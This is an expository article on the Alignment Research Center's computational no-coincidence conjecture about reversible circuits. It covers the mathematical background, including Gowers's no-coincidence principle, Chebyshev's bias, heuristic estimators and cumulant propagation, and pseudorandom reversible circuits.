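# The computational no-coincidence conjecture and what complexity theory could tell AI alignment

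## Why mathematicians believe unproved statements, and why an AI alignment group cares

In theoretical computer science, the computational no-coincidence conjecture is about whether very surprising facts about computations always have short explanations that a computer can check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the safety of AI systems, published it in February 2025. The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which are one kind of computation, and an event that would almost never happen to such a circuit by chance. ARC's researchers believe that whenever the event does happen, something in the circuit's structure is responsible, and that a fairly short text can describe that structure.

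They hold the same belief about neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, and hope to use such explanations to judge whether a network is safe to rely on. The belief is older than the conjecture and comes from ordinary mathematics.

### Gowers's no-coincidence principle

Mathematicians are nearly certain of some unproved statements and doubtful about others. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (2023), the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers asked where these differences come from and whether they are rational.

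One of Gowers's examples is the number π. Most mathematicians believe that π is normal, which means that every string of digits appears in its decimal expansion as often as it would in a random sequence. Each digit would appear a tenth of the time, and the string 137 a thousandth of the time. Gowers described a proof as far out of reach. Nobody could even rule out that every digit of π is a 0 or a 1 from some point on.

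The 62.8 trillion digits of π known when Gowers wrote show no bias, which is good evidence that π is normal. But any finite stretch is a tiny part of an infinite expansion. Gowers instead argues that if π were not normal, there would have to be a reason for the bias, and almost every reason he can imagine would make the bias obvious within the first million digits.

The first of these steps is an instance of what he calls the no-coincidence principle: an "apparently outrageous coincidence" in mathematics always happens for a reason. He supports it with experience. For instance, the number e^(π√163) equals 262537412640768743.99999999999925..., which is within a trillionth of a whole number. Number theorists can explain this closeness, which would be astonishing luck for an arbitrary combination of e, π and a square root. They expand e^(π√163) as a series whose first two terms, 640,320³ and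 744, are whole numbers and whose remaining terms are tiny.

The word "outrageous" matters because small coincidences need no reason. For example, Gowers built a seven-digit number from five digits in the middle of 2^1200, worked out that such a number has about a 7% chance of being prime, and then found that his was prime.

The principle also explains what "probably" can mean where no chance is involved. π is either normal or not. On Gowers's account, someone who calls it almost certainly normal means that there is probably no reason for a bias, and that without a reason there will be no bias. This may also be why normality is so hard to prove. Gowers credits the number theorist Don Zagier with the idea that many problems in number theory are hard because the statement to be proved is exactly what one would expect, and an expected fact may have no particular explanation.

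Gowers adds a bolder version, in which greater coincidences tend to have explanations that are easier to find. ARC's conjecture is closer to this version because it requires a short explanation, not just any explanation. Neither version is precise enough to test. A believer could always respond to an unexplained coincidence by saying that the reason hasn't been found yet.

### A reason without a proof: Chebyshev's bias

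A reason in Gowers's sense can fall well short of a proof, as an example from the prime numbers shows. Every prime above 2 leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. In the long run the ratio of the two groups' sizes tends to 1, but in 1853 the Russian mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that the remainder-3 group is nearly always a little ahead. Granville and Martin's *Prime Number Races* lists 619 remainder-3 primes and 609 remainder-1 primes up to 10,000, and 4,808 and 4,783 up to 100,000. The remainder-1 primes first take the lead at 26,861, lose it at the next prime, 26,863, and do not regain it until 616,841.

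The imbalance comes from the squares of primes. Formulas that descend from Bernhard Riemann's work of 1859 count each prime as 1, each square of a prime as 1/2, and higher powers as less, and this total divides evenly between the two groups. The square of an odd number always leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, because (2m+1)² = 4m(m+1) + 1. All the squares of odd primes therefore count toward the remainder-1 group's share, which leaves room for fewer primes there. Granville and Martin find the same pattern on division by 3, 8 and 10, where the groups that contain squares of primes usually trail.

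This argument takes no account of the irregular fluctuations around the even share, which are sometimes large enough to reverse the lead. J. E. Littlewood's work of 1914 shows that the lead changes hands infinitely often. In 1994 Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak brought the fluctuations under control with two assumptions about the zeros of certain functions, the Dirichlet L-functions:

- The generalized Riemann hypothesis, by which all the relevant zeros lie on a single line. This limits the size of the fluctuations.
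- Linear independence, by which the heights of the zeros on that line satisfy no linear equation with whole-number coefficients. This stops the separate waves that make up the fluctuations from reinforcing one another too often.

Assuming both, they proved that the remainder-3 primes lead 99.59% of the time, where we count primes up to each number x and give that x a weight of 1/x.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, the post that announced the conjecture, gives Chebyshev's bias as an example of a coincidence that has a known reason but a proof only under "strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis". That description is now partly out of date. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis and of the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. He released it as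 about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that both this proof and a version of about 76,000 lines, which appeared five days later, passed all his checks.

The first assumption is therefore now a theorem. Hayani (2025), in *Chebyshev's bias without linear independence*, had already shown that this assumption alone implies a weighted form of Chebyshev's bias. If each prime p counts for 1/√p instead of 1, the remainder-3 primes are ahead at all but a share of points that shrinks to zero. This weighted form now holds without any assumption. The 99.59% figure, which is for the ordinary count, still depends on assuming linear independence.

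None of this changed the explanation by squares, which was convincing long before November 2026. The new proof is the opposite case, because the result has been certified but people have not yet absorbed the reasons it is true. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas themselves, which he thinks will probably take years.

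### The Alignment Research Center

Paul Christiano, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, founded ARC in 2021. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. ARC approaches it through theory, looking for explanations of why neural networks behave as they do.

A neural network is a long calculation that uses adjustable numbers called weights, many billions of them in the largest systems. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the network's outputs match the data. Trained weights give a far lower loss than random ones, which ARC finds surprising in the same sense that a bias in the digits of π would be. Weights chosen at random would almost never do as well. Training selected the weights for their low loss, which explains where they came from but not how this particular calculation arrives at good predictions. ARC wants to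 explain that in terms of the network's internal structure.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability also study the insides of networks, usually looking for parts that a person can understand. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) instead wants explanations that account for all of a network's low loss. Humans would not need to understand these explanations, because an algorithm would use them for safety tasks such as detecting when a network is behaving normally for abnormal reasons. Researchers disagree about whether explanations this complete exist. ARC infers from the no-coincidence principle that they do, but found in conversation that some researchers share the intuition and others do not. The two sides had little to argue over while the principle was informal, which was partly why a formal version was written.

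### Circuits and certificates

ARC chose circuits as the setting. A Boolean circuit is a network of wires, each carrying a 0 or a 1, joined by gates. An AND gate outputs 1 when both its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. For example, the circuit (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y) uses four gates to test whether exactly one of the bits x and y is 1.

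Circuits are simple objects, but a great deal of mathematics fits into them. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of Goldbach's conjecture, by which every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Take a circuit that reads five numbers k, p, q, a and b and outputs 1 when p + q = 2k and the product ab equals neither p nor q. Goldbach's conjecture is then the claim that for every k above 1 there are p and q for which the output is 1 whatever a and b are, as long as both exceed 1. (A circuit has a fixed number of wires, so strictly one needs a family of circuits, one for each size of k.)

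An AND gate destroys information. If its output is 0, the inputs may have been 00, 01 or 10. A reversible gate always gives different outputs for different inputs, so one can recover the input from the output. The NOT gate is reversible, and so is the Toffoli gate, which has three inputs and three outputs. It leaves the first two bits unchanged and flips the third when the first two are both 1.

| Input | Output |
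|---|---|
| 000 | 000 |
| 001 | 001 |
| 010 | 010 |
| 011 | 011 |
| 100 | 100 |
| 101 | 101 |
| 110 | 111 |
| 111 | 110 |

Each of the eight strings appears exactly once on the right. Applying the Toffoli gate twice restores the original bits. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends as the AND of the other two, so the gate computes AND without losing the inputs. A circuit made only of reversible gates is also reversible, and it permutes the possible strings of bits.

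Complexity theorists judge whether a computation is practical by comparing its running time with the size n of its input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps stays below some fixed polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³. Schoolbook multiplication of two n-digit numbers runs in polynomial time because it takes roughly n² steps, which is 10,000 for n = 100. Trying every input of a circuit with n input wires does not, because there are 2ⁿ inputs, or about 10³⁰ for n = 100.

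Some questions are hard to answer, but their answers are easy to check. Gowers invites his readers to find the two prime factors of 35,873,023, which is tedious by hand. But a single division confirms that 5,347 is a factor, which proves that the number has a factor between 1 and 6,000. Short evidence like this, which an algorithm can check in polynomial time, is called a certificate. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate.

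In coNP, the certificates are for "no" answers. For example, the answer to whether 35,873,023 has a factor strictly between 1 and 5,000 is "no", and the certificate is the complete factorization 5,347 × 6,709. Both factors are above 5,000, and a polynomial-time test confirms that both are prime, so there is no smaller factor in that range. Questions about factors are therefore in both NP and coNP, which Gowers points out is rare among natural problems.

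Circuits are the more typical case. Whether a circuit outputs 1 on every input is a question in coNP, because a single input that yields 0 is a certificate for "no". Nobody knows a kind of certificate for "yes" that is always short. One would exist if NP and coNP were the same class, which Gowers treats as an extraordinary thing to believe. ARC's conjecture also concerns a claim about all the inputs of a circuit, namely that no input of a certain form produces an output of the same form. But it requires only evidence weaker than a certificate, which a checking algorithm may sometimes accept even though the claim is false.

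Beliefs about such classes rest on the same kind of reasoning as the belief about π. Most theorists are confident that P, the class of questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, is smaller than NP. Gowers explains this confidence by a slightly broader "no-miracle principle". If the two classes were equal, the fact that numbers are easy to multiply would guarantee an easy way to factor them. Such a miracle would need a reason, and nobody sees what the reason could be.

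### From 2022 to 2025

ARC's published work on the subject begins with *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, November 2022), which posed the problem of building a heuristic estimator, an algorithm that turns arguments short of proof into best guesses. Gowers's paper appeared in 2023 in the first issue of the *Annals of Mathematics and Philosophy*. ARC formulated its conjecture about reversible circuits the same year and published it in February 2025, in a post with a section addressed to theoretical computer scientists.

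## Formalizing the presumption of independence

A computer can check a formal proof because logicians have defined exactly what counts as a proof. No such definition exists for good arguments that fall short of proof, such as the one that uses squares to explain Chebyshev's bias. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano and colleagues asked for a definition that covers these arguments.

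Christiano and colleagues concentrated on arguments that rest on a single kind of guess. Suppose we know the averages E[X] and E[Y] of two quantities X and Y, and want the average of their product. If we know nothing about how X and Y are related, we can guess that E[XY] = E[X]E[Y], which is exactly right when the two are independent. For two events, this means multiplying their probabilities to estimate the chance that both happen. This default is called the presumption of independence, and we revise the guess when someone points out a relation between X and Y. The mathematician Terence Tao had already stated the rule in a 2012 blog post. Christiano and colleagues wanted an algorithm that applies it.

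### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many such pairs.

A random integer x between 1 and N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm, and so is x + 2. If the two events were independent, both numbers would be prime with probability about 1/(ln N)², and there would be about N/(ln N)² such pairs up to N. That count grows without limit as N increases, so we would expect infinitely many pairs.

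In fact the events are related, because divisibility by small primes affects both numbers. Independence would give a 1/4 chance that x and x + 2 are both odd. But x + 2 is odd whenever x is, so the true chance is 1/2 and the estimate should double. For the prime 3, independence gives a (2/3)² = 4/9 chance that neither number is a multiple of 3. The true chance is 1/3, because x must leave remainder 2 on division by 3, so we multiply the estimate by (1/3)/(4/9) = 3/4. Each prime p above 2 contributes the factor (1 − 2/p)/(1 − 1/p)², which is 15/16 for 5 and 35/36 for 7. The product of the factors for all primes, including the factor of 2 for the prime 2, is about 1.32.

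For N = 1,000,000, the first estimate is about 5,200 pairs and the corrected one is about 6,900. The actual number is 8,169. Most of the remaining gap is there because primes are more common among smaller numbers than near N. Adding up 1.32/(ln x)² over all x up to N gives about 8,250.

Estimates like this are uncertain both because of chance and because the argument may leave out a relevant relation. Between 10,000 and 10,100, the uncorrected argument predicts about one pair of twin primes, and there happen to be four. The same reasoning predicts N/(ln N)² pairs of primes that differ by 1, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The probabilities in a heuristic argument account for chance but not for the risk of an overlooked relation.

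Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much a heuristic estimate can change. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is above 2. Christiano and colleagues treat "is a sum of two nth powers" and "is an nth power" as independent, and estimate a 2.8% chance of any solution for n = 4, 0.14% for n = 5 and 0.005% for all larger n together. For n = 2 and n = 3, the same argument predicts a solution with certainty. This is correct for n = 2, since 3² + 4² = 5², but wrong for n = 3. It fails there because a formula turns any solution into a larger one, and a more careful analysis shows that every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. Taking this into account changes the estimated probability for n = 3 from 1 to 0.

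Such a reversal is unusual. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions either, but the heuristic argument predicts infinitely many, spread very thinly. Noam Elkies proved Euler wrong in 1988. The smallest solution has d = 422,481.

Christiano and colleagues also sampled from Wikipedia's list of 105 unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of them. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because without a formal standard they could not rule out their own bias or tell how often an equally convincing argument supports a false claim.

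### What a heuristic estimator should do

A heuristic estimator takes a mathematical expression X and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and returns its best estimate of X given those arguments. It always returns a number, whereas a proof verifier, given a statement and a supposed proof, may leave the statement undecided. In later work, ARC writes the estimate as G(X | π₁, …, πₙ). To estimate the probability that a statement is true, we let X be 1 if it is true and 0 otherwise.

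The estimator is given heuristic arguments and has to combine them, because no heuristic argument settles a question alone. If Alice gives a reason to think X is large and Bob gives a reason to think it is small, the estimate should reflect both.

Christiano and colleagues want six properties:

- Constants: the estimate of a fixed number is that number.
- Linearity: the estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y. Genuine averages behave like this.
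- Respect for proofs: anyone who can prove that X ≥ 0 can turn the proof into an argument that keeps the estimate of X at 0 or above, whatever other arguments are present. This makes heuristic arguments at least as expressive as proofs.
- Independence of irrelevant arguments: an argument with no bearing on X leaves the estimate of X alone.
- Invariance to repetition and rearrangement: nobody can move the estimate by repeating an argument or changing the order.
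- Presumption of independence: if the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of the two separate estimates.

The properties about irrelevance and independence are informal because nobody has defined an "irrelevant" argument or a "reason to think" that two quantities are related.

One simple candidate, an estimator that accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds and returns the midpoint of the best bounds, violates linearity. Suppose A and B are complicated quantities that are each either 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more about them. The estimator gives 1/2 for AB, although 1/4 is the natural guess. It also gives 1/2 for each of A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). The four products always add up to 1, so linearity requires their estimates to add up to 1, but they add up to 2.

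Christiano and colleagues think that valid arguments will inevitably make some estimates worse. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimate of A + B + C is 0. A proof that A = 1 should raise the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and a correct proof has moved the estimate further from the true value.

Someone who wants to mislead can exploit this by computing only the positive terms of a long sum. Letting an opponent reply does not always help. Suppose each term of a sum is built from a value that is 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3. The value averages zero, but each argument for a high total reveals a 2, while each reply reveals only a −1. For some infinite sums of this kind, the debate drives the estimate to infinity although the true sum is finite. Christiano and colleagues conclude that the estimates are reasonable beliefs only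 if nobody has cherry-picked the arguments. They hope the problem is limited to badly behaved quantities like these, and say that otherwise the whole project would be in question.

The definition also admits a program that runs a circuit on 1,000 random inputs and returns the average output. If the output is 1 every time, this is better evidence than most heuristic arguments, but it does not explain why the circuit behaves that way. "Formalizing the presumption of independence" instead seeks a "deductive" estimator, which works forward from the structure of the circuit to its behaviour, but does not find a way to define this formally. Forbidding randomness would not be enough, because a program could choose its test inputs by a fixed rule that only looks random.

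### Estimating how often a circuit outputs 1

Number theory involves infinitely many numbers and many layers of definition. Christiano and colleagues proposed the simpler test case of estimating the probability that a given Boolean circuit outputs 1 when each input bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

The crudest method applies the presumption of independence at every gate. Each input to the circuit is 1 with probability 1/2. An AND gate whose inputs are 1 with probabilities p and q outputs 1 with probability pq, and an OR gate does so with probability 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).

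In the circuit (x OR y) AND (y OR z), each OR gate outputs 1 with probability 3/4, so the estimate for the whole circuit is 9/16. The true value is 10/16, because the circuit outputs 1 on five of the eight inputs: the four with y = 1, and the one with x = z = 1 and y = 0. The estimate is too low because the OR gates share the input y, which makes their outputs positively correlated.

Covariance measures this tendency. The covariance of X and Y is Cov(X, Y) = E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], which is 0 for independent quantities. To track covariances through a circuit, we first write the gates as arithmetic: a AND b is ab, and a OR b is a + b − ab. For sums, means and covariances simply add. For products the rules are

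E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

Cov(XY, W) = Cov(X, W)E[Y] + E[X]Cov(Y, W).

The rule for E[XY] is always exact, but the rule for Cov(XY, W) is a guess that ignores any relation that exists only among all three quantities. It is exact if X, Y and W are jointly normal.

Call the two OR gates u = x + y − xy and v = y + z − yz. A random bit has mean 1/2, and its covariance with itself (its variance) is 1/4. The calculation then runs as follows:

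1. Cov(xy, y) = 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, so Cov(u, y) = 0 + 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8.
2. u does not depend on z, so Cov(u, z) = 0 and Cov(u, yz) = 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/16.
3. Cov(u, v) = 1/8 + 0 − 1/16 = 1/16.
4. E[uv] = 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/16 = 10/16.

This is the true value.

Christiano and colleagues give a three-input circuit on which the crude method is much less accurate. The circuit ends in an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and those inputs come from two AND gates. Each AND gate outputs 1 with probability 3/8, so the estimate is 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64. But the AND gates share an input and usually agree. The circuit outputs 1 only on the inputs 100 and 001, so the true probability is 16/64.

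One circuit with these numbers is (u AND w) XOR (v AND w), where u and v are the OR gates above and w is x XOR z. Tracking covariances through it gives 10/64, which reduces the error from 14/64 to 6/64. The remaining error comes from a relation among u, v and w that no covariance between two gates captures. Neither u nor v is correlated with w, but when w is 1, exactly one of x and z is 1, so u and v can both be 1 only if y is 1.

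Statisticians measure such relations with joint cumulants. The cumulant of one quantity is its mean, and the cumulant of two is their covariance. For three, it is what remains of E[XYZ] after we subtract everything that the means and covariances account for:

E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X].

For u, v and w this is −1/16. Christiano and colleagues generalized the covariance method to "cumulant propagation", which tracks cumulants of larger groups and treats any it does not track as 0. They report that tracking more cumulants kept improving the estimates in practice but required more computation.

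### Where covariance tracking breaks down

A circuit with a thousand gates has about half a million pairs of gates and far more groups of three or four, so an argument in cumulant propagation lists the pairs or larger groups worth tracking. The estimator treats the cumulants of all the others as 0. A good list keeps the calculation quick and includes the relations that matter.

An incomplete list can lead to impossible results. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and the list includes the pairs XY and YZ, which both have covariance 0.9, but omits XZ. With Cov(X, Z) set to 0, the estimated average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is

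6 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2(0) = −1.2.

A square cannot have a negative average. The mistake is treating X and Z as unrelated, which they cannot be when both follow Y closely. A better guess for their covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which brings the estimate to 0.42.

Tracking the covariance of every pair fixes the problem for covariances, but higher cumulants can also lead to impossible estimates. For a single quantity with mean 0, variance 1 and fourth cumulant 100, setting the sixth cumulant to 0 gives an estimate below −8,000 for the average of another square, which can't be negative. Christiano and colleagues knew of no way to fix these cases without an exponential slowdown. Cumulant propagation can also give a Boolean circuit a "probability" below 0 or above 1.

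It is easy to prove that a square is never negative, so these results violate respect for proofs. Cumulant propagation has the other five properties. One could replace every negative estimate of a square by 0, but this discards the information that went into the estimate and, in its simple form, breaks linearity. One could also disregard the covariances that cause the negative estimates, but they are often good evidence. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties.

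*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) shows that, for Boolean circuits, linearity and respect for proofs are compatible when no other properties are required. Neyman's polynomial-time algorithm collects every linear inequality that the arguments prove. It adds the equations that must hold between a circuit and the smaller circuits obtained by fixing some of its inputs, then finds numbers that satisfy the whole system. However, uninformative arguments also change the algorithm's estimates, which the 2022 list of properties was meant to prevent.

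Neyman also tried a statistical approach on formulas made of five clauses joined by AND, where each clause is an OR of three variables or their negations. A random clause is true for 7/8 of inputs, so the default estimate for the share of inputs that make the formula true is (7/8)⁵, or about 51%. To refine this estimate, Neyman took each variable in turn and averaged this share over all formulas that negate that variable in the same places. These averages are easy to compute, and he added up their differences from the default. On 10,000 random formulas with ten variables, this sum explained 78% of the variation in the actual shares.

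This method can also return values outside the range from 0 to 1. Neyman proves that an estimator that always stays within the range must give up another desirable property. For any single input, a proof that the circuit's output is at least 0 can keep the estimate for that input at 0 or above. But a linear estimator can't be expected to accept one argument that does this for all inputs at once.

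### What the 2022 paper asked for

Christiano and colleagues invited other researchers to find any estimator with the six properties, and a better way to estimate a circuit's output probability. They also wanted an estimator that accepts as many good informal arguments as possible and rejects bad ones.

"Formalizing the presumption of independence" suggests testing this last goal on a collection of examples in which a heuristic argument gives an answer that experts would be very surprised to see overturned, such as the estimate for twin primes. A formal version of the argument should bring the estimator to this answer, and the estimate should stay close to it whatever arguments an adversary adds. An argument that moves the estimate far away is probably spurious in these cases. Someone could pass the test by writing the expected answers into the estimator, so the researchers planned to keep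 a private set of examples for testing.

"Formalizing the presumption of independence" describes this task as difficult even in a narrow domain. For instance, Harald Cramér's model of the primes treats each number x as prime with probability 1/ln x and justifies many conjectures in number theory. But mathematicians use judgment to decide when the model applies and which corrections to make. If an argument could impose any true fact about the primes on the model, it could reach any conclusion.

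### The search for a further property

ARC published its next paper on the subject, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton et al., 2024), in October 2024, although ARC says most of the work dates from 2023. The paper starts from the idea that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, because if it could, it should already have corrected them.

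The running example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no information about the digits, the estimator treats each as 4.5 on average, so its estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. After proofs for all twenty digits, the estimate equals the true value, 78. Before seeing any of these proofs, the estimator should predict that its later estimate will be 90 on average, because it has no information that favors a rise or a fall.

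In general, let Π be a set of arguments and Π′ a part of it. The property they call iterated estimation is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

It is modeled on the law of iterated expectations, which says that what a person now expects their later expectation to be equals their present expectation. Under a related property, error orthogonality, the error in the estimate of Y should look uncorrelated with any other estimate the estimator has made from the same arguments or fewer. If it were correlated, adding a multiple of that other estimate would improve the estimate of Y.

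Both properties are hard to use. An estimator might satisfy iterated estimation by recognizing expressions of this nested form and returning the required answer, without reasoning any better. The equations also contain the estimator's own code, so they give little guidance on how it should treat simple expressions.

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a more concrete requirement, which they call accuracy. Over a chosen distribution of similar problems, the errors should average to 0 and be uncorrelated with the estimates that went into the result. Merging several estimates by linear regression achieves this if we can compute how strongly they overlap.

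This can be very hard. One of their test problems is to find the average product of n correlated normal variables with mean 0. The answer is a sum over all ways of dividing the variables into pairs. For four variables it is

Cov(1,2)Cov(3,4) + Cov(1,3)Cov(2,4) + Cov(1,4)Cov(2,3),

and the number of terms grows exponentially with n. An estimate can add up a well-organized part of this sum. To merge two such estimates by regression, one must know how many terms they share. Christiano and colleagues show how to turn a logical formula into two estimates whose number of shared terms equals the number of ways to make the formula true. Counting these is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the certificates for any problem in NP. They conjecture that no other exact way of merging the estimates is efficient either. Random sampling gives an approximate merge, but it can take exponential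 time when the two estimates are nearly identical.

The other test problem in "Formalizing the presumption of independence" is the permanent of a square matrix. To compute it, we choose one entry from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiply the chosen entries, and add up the products for all possible choices. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the permanent is 1×4 + 2×3 = 10. Different presumptions of independence lead to three simple estimates. The estimate is 10.5 using only the row sums, 12 using only the column sums, and 12.5 using only the sum of all entries.

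For matrices without negative entries, a natural way to combine the three estimates is to multiply the row and column estimates and divide by the third, which here gives 10.5 × 12 / 12.5 = 10.08. This combination does not satisfy the accuracy requirement. Regression does, but it can give a negative estimate for the permanent of a matrix with no negative entries. For example, if a 3 × 3 matrix contains a single 1 and eight zeros, the row and column estimates are 0, and the third is positive but receives a negative weight.

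Accuracy also depends on the chosen distribution of problems, and there is often no obvious choice for a single expression. Christiano and colleagues concluded that accuracy is not an adequate substitute for the two original properties, but they had no satisfactory alternative. They left open how to merge arguments sensibly and how to handle cherry-picked ones. Their next idea was to model the distribution of the intermediate values inside a neural network. ARC has since reorganized its research around estimates that can compete with random sampling.

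### Whether an explanation always exists

All of this work concerns what an estimator should do with an argument it is given. An estimator could have every desired property and still be of little use if some surprising facts had no explanation.

Christiano and colleagues discuss this possibility in an appendix to the 2022 paper. They call an estimator sound if, whenever some arguments push a true statement's estimated probability towards 0, further arguments can bring it back up. They write that finding a deductive estimator that is even plausibly sound would amount to saying that "everything happens for a reason". They doubt that anyone could prove an interesting estimator sound, since the proof would have to rule out every grand coincidence in mathematics.

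For circuits, soundness in this form is too easy to achieve. If a circuit with n inputs always outputs 1, trying all 2ⁿ inputs proves it. Such a proof explains very little, because it replaces one surprising fact with 2ⁿ separate checks that all happen to give 1. A useful principle must therefore limit the length of the explanation. Christiano and colleagues sketch such a limit, but they state it in terms of the estimates a good heuristic estimator would give, and they had no such estimator. ARC needed a precise way to ask whether short explanations exist without first building the algorithm that would evaluate them.

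## What the conjecture says, and the versions it replaced

The Alignment Research Center avoided the need for the missing estimator by restricting the conjecture to one surprising property of one kind of circuit. The Center conjectures only that some algorithm, given the right hint, can recognize when a circuit might have this property for a reason.

### The statement

A reversible circuit C with 3n wires turns each string of 3n bits into another. C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, the verifier, which reads C together with a text π, the advice string, and meets two conditions:

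1. For every C with property P, some π makes V accept, and the length of this π is polynomial in the size of C.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

If the last n of the 3n wires start at 0 and only the last n are read at the end, the circuit computes a function from 2n bits to n bits. P means that this function never outputs n zeros. If the function were random, each of its 2ⁿ possible outputs would come from about 2ⁿ of the 2²ⁿ inputs. We call an input to the circuit a hit if both it and its output end in n zeros, so a circuit has P when it has no hits.

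The smallest case, n = 1, has three wires, and the inputs that end in 0 are 000, 010, 100 and 110. P requires the outputs for all four to end in 1. The Toffoli gate does not have P, because it sends 000 to 000. Of the 40,320 ways to permute the eight strings, 4! × 4! = 576 have P, which is one in 70.

V must be a single algorithm that works for every n. Accepting everything meets the first condition and rejecting everything meets the second, so the difficulty is meeting both. V cannot look for hits by trying all 2²ⁿ inputs, because that takes exponential time.

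The advice string only has to exist, like a certificate in NP; nobody needs to be able to find it efficiently. But the second condition covers every possible advice string, so π must not determine which evidence V checks. Suppose V ran C on 1,000 inputs listed in π and accepted if none was a hit. Only about one in 2ⁿ of the relevant inputs is a hit, so for large n almost every circuit would have a list that makes V accept. Heuristic estimators have the same cherry-picking problem.

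ARC suspects that π need not be much longer than the description of the circuit. Its length could be "quasi-linear", which allows an extra logarithmic factor. ARC also concedes that the formal statement is weaker than the idea behind it. ARC wants π to describe structure in the circuit, but a verifier could satisfy both conditions with advice that can't be interpreted that way.

The 99% applies to all random circuits, including any that have P. Since V must accept those for some π, the conjecture can only be true if at most 1% of random circuits have P. A follow-up post, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, applies the 99% only to circuits without P. Jacob Hilton of ARC finds this wording slightly more natural. He points out that the two versions are equivalent if the share of random circuits with P tends to 0, and that otherwise P would not be an outrageous coincidence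 and ARC would have to abandon the conjecture. Raising the figure to 100% of the circuits without P would turn the conjecture into the claim that NP = coNP.

### What a random reversible circuit is

ARC does not think the exact distribution of random circuits matters much, as long as the circuits are deep enough to mix their inputs well. Its example is a circuit with 3n wires and n² layers. Each layer randomly divides the wires into n groups of three and passes each group through a gate chosen uniformly at random from the 8! = 40,320 one-to-one functions on three bits. For n = 10, the circuit has 30 wires, 100 layers and 1,000 gates.

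The choice of gates matters. Toffoli gates alone would always send the all-zeros string to itself, so no circuit would have P. Gates on only two wires are too simple. *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* (Gay, He and colleagues, 2025) notes that they generate only affine functions, in which each output bit is the XOR of some input bits, possibly flipped. Looking for a hit in such a circuit means solving n linear equations in 2n unknowns, which is easy.

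With three-bit gates, one can prove that random circuits resemble random permutations in a limited sense. Take any k different inputs to a random circuit. If the joint distribution of the k outputs is within a distance ε of k different strings drawn at random, the circuit is ε-approximately k-wise independent. (The distance is the largest difference in the probability of any event.)

Gay and colleagues prove this for "brickwork" circuits, whose gates act on neighboring wires in a fixed, staggered pattern. For m wires in a line, a depth of about mk² is enough for ε = 2^(−mk), ignoring logarithmic factors. For m wires on a square grid, a depth of about √m·k³ is enough for ε = 2^(−√m·k).

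The proof follows a list of k strings through the circuit at once. Each random gate changes the list a little, so the list takes a random walk over all possible lists. The influence of the starting list fades at a rate that depends on the walk's spectral gap, the difference between the two largest eigenvalues of its matrix of transition probabilities. Gay and colleagues prove a lower bound on this gap with techniques physicists developed for systems of many quantum particles.

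This theorem does not exactly cover ARC's circuits, which regroup their wires in every layer. *More Efficient k-wise Independent Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits via log-Sobolev Inequalities* (2024) comes closer, because it studies circuits in which each gate acts on three randomly chosen wires. It proves that about mk·log(1/ε) gates are enough, again up to logarithmic factors. For fixed k and ε exponentially small in n, this is on the order of n² gates, whereas ARC's circuits have n³.

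It is only a conjecture that random reversible circuits are pseudorandom, meaning that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell them from random permutations by running them. Proving k-wise independence would rule out all such algorithms only if k grew faster than any polynomial, because an algorithm may try any polynomial number of inputs. The size of the circuits would then also have to grow faster than any polynomial. Gowers suggested in 1996 that polynomial-size circuits are nonetheless pseudorandom. *Towards general-purpose program obfuscation via local mixing* says that this conjecture is only implicit in his paper and that a later survey made it explicit.

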